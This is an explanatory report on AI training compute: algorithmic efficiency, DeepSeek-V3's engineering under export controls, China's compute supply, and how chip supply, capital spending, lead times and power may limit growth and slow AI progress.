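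Newer chips are also built for 4-bit arithmetic. The B300's peak speed is 13.5 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, six times its 16-bit peak. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, with results close to those of an 8-bit version. By the rule of six, that run took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence about how well 4-bit training works for the largest models.

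### Reaching the same result with less compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. If an old method took 100 units of compute and a new one takes 25, efficiency has risen fourfold.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports how much less compute newer algorithms need for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network, and counted the operations. By 2018 the best network needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet, and by 2019 EfficientNet needed 44 times less, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as much arithmetic per pass. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

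The 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 of its 90 passes, when it had almost reached its final accuracy. But the method doesn't count the earlier progress that made AlexNet's accuracy possible, so Hernandez and Brown thought they had probably underestimated overall progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates efficiency gains statistically instead of by retraining old models. It fits a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, in which parameters and data become more effective every year, to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew almost threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to yearly growth of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

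Over nine years, this amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not seen a gain that large in their data. Their method also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Newer models usually had more compute too, so it is hard to tell whether compute or algorithms improved them.

### Savings from mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are one source of these savings. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of six, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An ordinary model with 671 billion parameters would have taken 18 times as much.

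The real saving is much smaller than 18-fold, because an ordinary model of that size would probably perform better. A fair comparison is with the compute an ordinary model would need to perform equally well. Using earlier research, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this saving is about twofold. In exchange, the model needs more memory and communication.

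The saving also depends on keeping all the experts busy. Many developers add a penalty to the loss when the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mainly used a simpler correction. After each update, it made the router slightly less likely to choose overloaded experts and slightly more likely to choose underused ones.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

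Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the newer components each saved less than half of the compute. Together with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, they gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts models, better training text and better ways of dividing text into tokens, the total was under 100-fold.

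They then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage grew as the target loss fell. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a moderate loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives the following gains.

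| Change | Estimated gain in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan and colleagues' balance of parameters and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with compute and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, a large developer got thousands of times more out of its compute, while someone training tiny models gained perhaps 20-fold, less than they gained from better hardware.

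The finding that transformers gain more at larger scale seems solid, but the exact figure of 352 does not. At 20 tokens per parameter, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model with about 10 billion parameters. That is hundreds of times larger than any model in the experiments, so a small error in the slope of either curve would change the result a lot. Better settings might also have helped the LSTMs. Ho and colleagues' statistical fit gives the transformer a gain of only about 7-fold, with a range of 3 to 46.

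### Does finding new algorithms take more compute?

If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a shortage of compute could also slow the search for better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues argue that an important invention may look unimpressive in small experiments, or even make small models worse, so a developer without much compute might reject it.

Two examples suggest that small experiments may be enough to find a good idea but not to learn how to use it at full size. Transformers already clearly beat LSTMs in small experiments, so researchers did not need a huge run to notice them. But Kaplan and colleagues recommended the wrong balance of parameters and data partly because their models were small, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it with larger ones.

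*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains have favoured large scale but offers another explanation. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms suited to larger runs. If compute had stopped growing, they might have put more effort into methods that work well with a fixed amount.

The difference matters for forecasts. Suppose that A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is:

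capability = A × T

In an extreme case of scale-dependence, it would be:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With A and T both at 10, either formula gives 100. If A rises to 100 while T stays at 10, the first formula gives 1,000 but the second still gives 100. If the second formula is right, even AI systems that invented much better algorithms would achieve little until developers had more compute. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since many of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested also helped small models.

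### How DeepSeek worked around slower links

China offers a partial test of how far efficiency can replace compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the original limits. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes it as similar to the H100, but with NVLink bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, counting both directions.

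DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 2024. Tensor parallelism would have been slow over the H800's weaker links between chips, so DeepSeek divided the model by layers and experts instead. Even so, without further changes, the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating.

DeepSeek reduced this traffic by sending each token to at most four of the eight servers that hold the experts. Without this limit, the eight experts chosen for a token could all be on different servers, and the token's data would have to cross the slow network up to eight times. With the limit, the data travels once to each server and then reaches the right chips over NVLink, which is about three times as fast as the network. DeepSeek also sent these activations as 8-bit numbers, half the size of 16-bit ones.

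The chips exchanged most of the remaining data while calculating. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one portion of text with the backward pass of another, so a chip can work on one portion while data for the other is travelling. Text enters the pipeline from both ends, which also shortens the idle periods, but the chips have to store two copies of the parameters and reserve some of their processing units for communication.

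Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. By the rule of six, each chip averaged about 340 teraFLOP/s, or 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak. That is slightly less than the 400 teraFLOP/s of Llama 3.1 405B, even though DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit. DeepSeek saved mainly by doing less arithmetic, rather than by getting unusually high speeds from its chips. Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as much training compute, yet DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed the other open models of the time.

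### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.576 million for training V3 is the cost of 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers pre-training, post-training and teaching the model to handle longer texts. It leaves out earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. It also appears to leave out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek used to improve V3.

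V3 was cheap to train, but $5.6 million would not have been enough to develop it. At the H100's release price, 2,048 chips would cost about $70 million, not counting servers or buildings. If V3's training made up the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, its total research compute would have cost about $25 million to $58 million.

### How scarce is compute in China?

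Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, makes fewer and slower chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. The Ascend 950DT, which Huawei planned to start mass-producing late in 2026, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Export controls keep advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei partly makes up for this by joining 384 chips with fast links, while Nvidia joins 72 in one of its racks. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

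The result is visible in Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, then estimated how much power the buildings could use and how many chips that could support. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

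Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly 60% more than at Amazon's New Carlisle data centre. Still, at 30% utilisation the site could do about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than 50 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Chinese developers therefore have enough compute for large training runs, though not for as many as their American competitors.

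They also have other sources of compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It combines one estimate based on court cases and press reports about missing chips, with an allowance for undetected smuggling, and another that multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The combined estimate is about a third of China's total compute, but the range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

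Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally permit. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that puts this capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
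| Foreign chips that Chinese companies rent, 2026 | about 1 million |
| For comparison: Nvidia's production in 2026 | 23 million |

China is therefore an imperfect test of what developers can do without advanced chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia hardware. Some Chinese developers have also trained on the outputs of American models, which lets them benefit from other companies' compute.

Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at nine months in November 2026, up from three to six months. This is one commentator's estimate, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, their combined effect grows 15-fold a year, and a sevenfold gap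 equals about nine months of growth. The match may be a coincidence, since national totals do not show how much compute any one developer has.

Parekh also reports that the American government and AI companies moved in November to cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and model outputs. If they succeed, the next few years will be a better test. DeepSeek is already preparing to rely more on Chinese hardware. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028.

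### How much of a slowdown could efficiency offset?

Suppose that the growth of training compute slows from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. Algorithmic efficiency keeps growing threefold a year. Faster chips are already part of the growth in compute, so we shouldn't count them again:

before: 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year

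after: 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year

A 225-fold gain takes two years at the old rate and 2.7 years at the new one. Algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year to make up the whole difference, which is near the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

The delay is longer if algorithmic gains depend on compute. Suppose the 88% share from Gundlach and colleagues also applies to future progress. When compute grows fivefold a year, the scale-dependent part of the threefold algorithmic gain is 3^0.88, or about 2.6-fold, which is roughly the growth in compute raised to the power 0.6. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead, this part falls to about 1.7-fold, and overall algorithmic efficiency grows only about twofold a year.

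The table also includes a harsher case, in which spending stops growing and compute rises only as fast as chips get cheaper.

| Case | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Combined | Years to gain 225-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.0 |
| Slower growth, independent algorithms | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 2.7 |
| Slower growth, scale-dependent algorithms | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 3.4 |
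| Flat spending, independent algorithms | 1.3× | 3× | 4× | 3.9 |
| Flat spending, scale-dependent algorithms | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 9.4 |

The scale-dependent cases are probably too pessimistic, because developers short of compute would look harder for methods that suit what they have. The independent cases probably err in the other direction by assuming that a compute shortage would not slow research at all. If compute growth halved, progress that used to take two years would therefore probably take about three. If spending stopped growing, progress would depend mainly on how much algorithms can improve without larger training runs, which nobody has measured at the scale of today's largest models.

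## Is the growth of compute slowing, and which limit binds first?

Whether compute growth is slowing depends on which compute one counts. The table separates four quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | About 6-fold in 2023, 2.5-fold since 2024 |
| World stock, meaning all AI chips sold so far | About 3-fold in 2025, 2.6-fold in the latest year |
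| One developer's fleet (OpenAI's), owned or rented | About 4-fold in 2024 and in 2025 |
| The largest training run | About 5-fold from 2020, perhaps 1.6-fold since early 2025 |

### Sales, stock and fleets

Nvidia's H100 accounted for most of the surge in 2023. In Epoch AI's sales database, the Nvidia and Google chips sold in the last quarter of 2022 total about 91,000 H100-equivalents. A year later the figure was about 534,000, and nearly four fifths of that was the H100. Growth since then has been slower but steady. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom ships doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

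Growth in the stock of AI chips lags growth in sales. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, so about 13 million of them were new. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. The stock would then grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, gradually approaching 2.5-fold a year. The recent fall in the stock's growth rate is therefore a delayed effect of the slowdown after 2023, not a sign of a new one.

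Developers' chip fleets have grown faster. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years. It estimates that Google DeepMind had 1.6 million at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Its estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers.

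### Why capacity for AI agents grew faster than compute

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

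Memory probably explains most of this. Memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a model generates text, is growing faster than arithmetic speed, but that accounts for only a factor of 1.2. Memory capacity also matters, because agents work with long texts that need large KV caches. SemiAnalysis explains that when the caches no longer fit in high-bandwidth memory, the software has to move some of them to slower memory.

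Kimi K2.6, for example, has 500 gigabytes of parameters and needs about 4.5 gigabytes of cache per user at 128,000 tokens. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for 31 users, or about four per chip. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s has 20.7 terabytes, enough for about 4,500 users, or 62 per chip. Each GB300 therefore has room for 16 times as many users as an H100, though it does only about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. The practical gain is smaller, because an operator can spread one copy of the model over several H100 servers and the rack would run short of bandwidth before it ran out of memory.

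The capacity to run agents can't grow faster than arithmetic capacity for long, because arithmetic becomes the limit once memory is plentiful. Demand may be growing faster than both. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens rises about tenfold a year, based on several rough indicators such as the number of tokens Google processes.

### How long can two developers outgrow everyone else?

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's stock of AI compute grows only while other companies use most of that stock. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You calculates how long that might last. He estimates that the two companies used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and image, video and scientific models.

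Suppose the two start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales suggest, the share doubles in a year and a half.

The difficulty starts well before the share reaches 100%, because developers expand mainly by taking newly made chips. If the stock grows g-fold in a year, the two companies need this much of the new supply:

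share of new chips = share of stock at the start of the year × (4 − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

| Year | Share of stock at year's end (world grows 3-fold) | Share of new chips needed | Share of stock at year's end (world grows 2.5-fold) | Share of new chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27% | 30% | 32% | 40% |
| 2027 | 36% | 40% | 51% | 64% |
| 2028 | 47% | 53% | 82% | 102% |
| 2029 | 63% | 71% | impossible | impossible |
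| 2030 | 84% | 95% | impossible | impossible |

At the slower rate, the two companies would need every AI chip sold in 2028 and a few more. They can take over some chips that others already use. Anthropic, for instance, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. But much of the existing supply is under long contracts, and Google, Meta and xAI want to grow as well. Together with OpenAI and Anthropic, they probably used a third to a half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

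OpenAI's plans imply slightly slower growth. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power a little over threefold, since newer chips do more computation per watt.

### What fourfold growth would cost after that

Once the headroom is gone, large developers can increase their compute fourfold a year only if the world's stock grows as fast. In 2025, newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold while hyperscalers' capex grew about 70%, so a dollar of capex bought about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. If compute per dollar keeps improving at that rate, capex must grow 2.5-fold every year to sustain fourfold growth in compute. If it improves by only a third a year, which is closer to the long-run trend for AI chips, capex must triple every year.

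| Year | Capex growing 2.5-fold | Capex growing 3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.5 trillion | $3 trillion |
| 2029 | $6.3 trillion | $9 trillion |
| 2030 | $16 trillion | $27 trillion |

The starting point of $1 trillion is already almost 1% of world output. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects companies and governments to spend nearly that much on data centres in 2026, and calls this one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilisations in history. Sixteen trillion dollars would be roughly 15% of world output. You concludes that compute growth at the leading developers will slow within a few years unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

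He doesn't expect a sudden stop, and a simple calculation supports this view. Suppose the stock of computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year and capex then stays flat. The computing power sold each year then rises only 32% annually, as chips get cheaper. If old chips stay in use, the stock still grows 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second.

### Longer lead times

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argued that investors will pay for smaller increases and see what each one earns before deciding on the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Larger investments take longer to get from planning a project to releasing the model, so the wait before each decision grows too.

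| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

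Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch AI expected one around 2035. Counting a year of delay once for each tenfold increase would push the date back only about two years, but the delays accumulate in this model. The size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same essay, Epoch AI gives eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible.

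The argument has other weak points, and Epoch AI itself raises several of them. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes about two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and can open a large site one building at a time. Investors may also not need to wait for the finished product. Anthropic's lenders, for example, committed much of their money before its revenue rose sharply.

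So far, events have gone against the forecast. OpenAI's compute budget is set to triple in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold trend. The essay forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, but in June 2026 Epoch AI expected it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019. Since August 2024, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

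Growth in the size of the largest data centre may pause, though. On the June 2026 schedule, Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, remains the largest until Google's Goodnight data centre reaches 2 million in October 2027. If the schedule holds, the capacity of the largest site will double only about every ten months between mid-2026 and January 2028. Total capacity can keep growing in the meantime, because several other sites were due to reach about a million in late 2026.

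### Longer training runs

The training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that if this trend continues, training time will reach the economic limit of about nine months around May 2027.

The limit exists because a developer that starts a long run is largely committed to the chips and methods of that day, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date and its training starts T years earlier. Each year, chips offer 1.35 times as much compute per dollar and algorithms get three times as efficient. Every day of training is therefore worth about four times as much (1.35 × 3 = 4.05) if the start is a year later:

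value of the run ∝ T ÷ 4.05^T

This is highest at T = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The limit is not strict, since a run of six months or a full year still achieves about 94% of the maximum.

If training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will fall from the earlier fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster. They have chips to add: at 30% utilisation, Colossus 2 alone could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, almost three times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. The modest growth of the largest known runs since early 2025 is therefore due more to how developers divide their compute than to a physical limit on a single run.

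### Electric power

Running AI chips takes a lot of electricity. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) cites a Stanford University report that puts AI's worldwide power use at 29.6 gigawatts in 2025. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI's power needs have roughly doubled every year and that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

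The world has enough electricity, since data centres of all kinds use only about 1.5% of it, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The problem is getting enough of it to particular places quickly. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that gas turbines and transformers have become harder to obtain and that a growing queue of projects is delaying grid connections.

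Developers can get around these delays, but the workarounds have drawbacks. xAI installed its own gas turbines in Memphis, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, then rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. Data centres could also draw less power when demand peaks. Ostrovsky notes that if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25% in this way, the American grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare, though the technical problems are considerable.

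Power is also cheap compared with the equipment it runs. Nvidia's chief executive puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at up to $50 billion, The Information reports, while operating a gigawatt-scale site costs about $0.9 billion a year. A company that can afford the chips can therefore afford to pay much more than usual for electricity.

Even so, power could become a serious limit later in the decade. If AI's power demand doubled every year from 29.6 gigawatts, it would reach nearly 950 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with a total capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts for all American power plants. The IEA expects much slower growth, with the electricity use of AI-focused data centres tripling by 2030, or rising about 25% a year if the starting point is 2025. If chips do about 1.3 times as much computation per watt each year, compute could then grow only 1.6-fold a year. The IEA's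 satellite tracking also shows that many planned on-site gas plants are still at an early stage. Such plants have trouble with AI's sudden swings in demand, which is one reason developers are adding batteries.

### Comparing the limits

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each limit would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
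|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be possible. It projected that power would be the first limit and chip production the second, and mostly did not address whether anyone would pay for such a run.

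Epoch AI based its estimate of power demand on Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would be four times as energy-efficient by 2030, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again and that runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected American data centres to have about 30 gigawatts available for AI in 2030, of which one company might use 8 for a single run.

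The estimate of power supply now looks too low. AI worldwide used about 30 gigawatts in 2025, a large share of it in the United States. Chips have been scarce since the study came out. So far, then, chip supply has limited growth before power has, the reverse of what Epoch AI expected.

The forecast of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run by 2030 is still within reach. To get there from GPT-6 Astra, the largest run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, it would reach only about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The forecast run would need about 30 million H100-equivalents if it lasted 8.6 months at 30% utilisation. That is more than the entire stock at the end of 2025, but slightly less than 2026 sales if these grow 2.5-fold. If compute per dollar keeps improving at its usual rate, the run would cost a little over $40 billion, about what Anthropic now spends on all its compute in a year.

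The supply of chips and memory is the tightest limit on developers' fleets now and probably will be through 2027. Money will likely become the tightest limit around 2028, when the largest developers run out of other companies' compute to absorb and further fourfold growth would require capex to more than double each year. Power is harder to rank. It already delays individual sites, and it could become a tighter limit than money if grid connections and turbines stay scarce. Communication between chips will limit most developers later, since even the cautious estimates put the start of serious losses at around 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times today's largest known run.

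### What would a slowdown do to AI progress?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect time horizons.

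Their model assumes that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. A slowdown therefore hurts twice. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

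Growth here means doublings per year, so if compute doubles half as often, so does the time horizon.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Ten times the training compute was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was similar in both families. But they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to shrink somewhat for the largest models.

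They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because AI would reach that milestone later, after more years of slow compute growth. If the returns to compute shrink, the delays would be longer, and AI that completes week-long tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

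These dates already look too late. OpenAI has since raised its spending projections considerably, which would postpone the slowdown. More importantly, time horizons are growing faster, but compute growth has not risen to match. Time horizons doubled every seven months in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, but METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By the rule above, compute would have to double almost twice as often as before, and none of the measures in this section shows that. Part of the change may come from METR's newer, harder tasks. Any change they don't explain must come from better training methods contributing more than the model allows.

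The model also assumes that AI systems will not become good enough at research to keep improving algorithms without more compute. If they did, progress could speed up even as compute growth slows. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### Could AI pay for its own growth?

Money will limit the growth of compute only if AI companies' income can't grow as fast as the cost of compute. Anthropic's income has so far grown faster, and its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If such growth continues, Epoch AI expects lenders to finance much larger projects.

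Anthropic's revenue would have to keep growing at its third-quarter rate of 47% a quarter for a long time to pay for fourfold growth in compute. After three years, its annualised revenue would have risen from $81 billion to about $8 trillion, enough to cover the $6.3 trillion of capex in the table above for 2029. Anthropic's revenue would then equal around 7% of today's world output. That could happen only if AI took over a large part of the world's work or made the economy grow much faster. Some economic models predict such growth. One of them, GATE, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Epoch AI, which built GATE, calls that result dubious.

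More money wouldn't shorten every delay. In the next year or two, it mostly lets rich developers outbid others for chips that exist or are already on order, which increases their share but hardly changes the total. AI and robots might eventually speed up construction, but there is little evidence yet of how much. For fourfold growth in 2029, chip makers would need to be building much of the extra factory space by 2027, before anyone knows whether the revenue will come.
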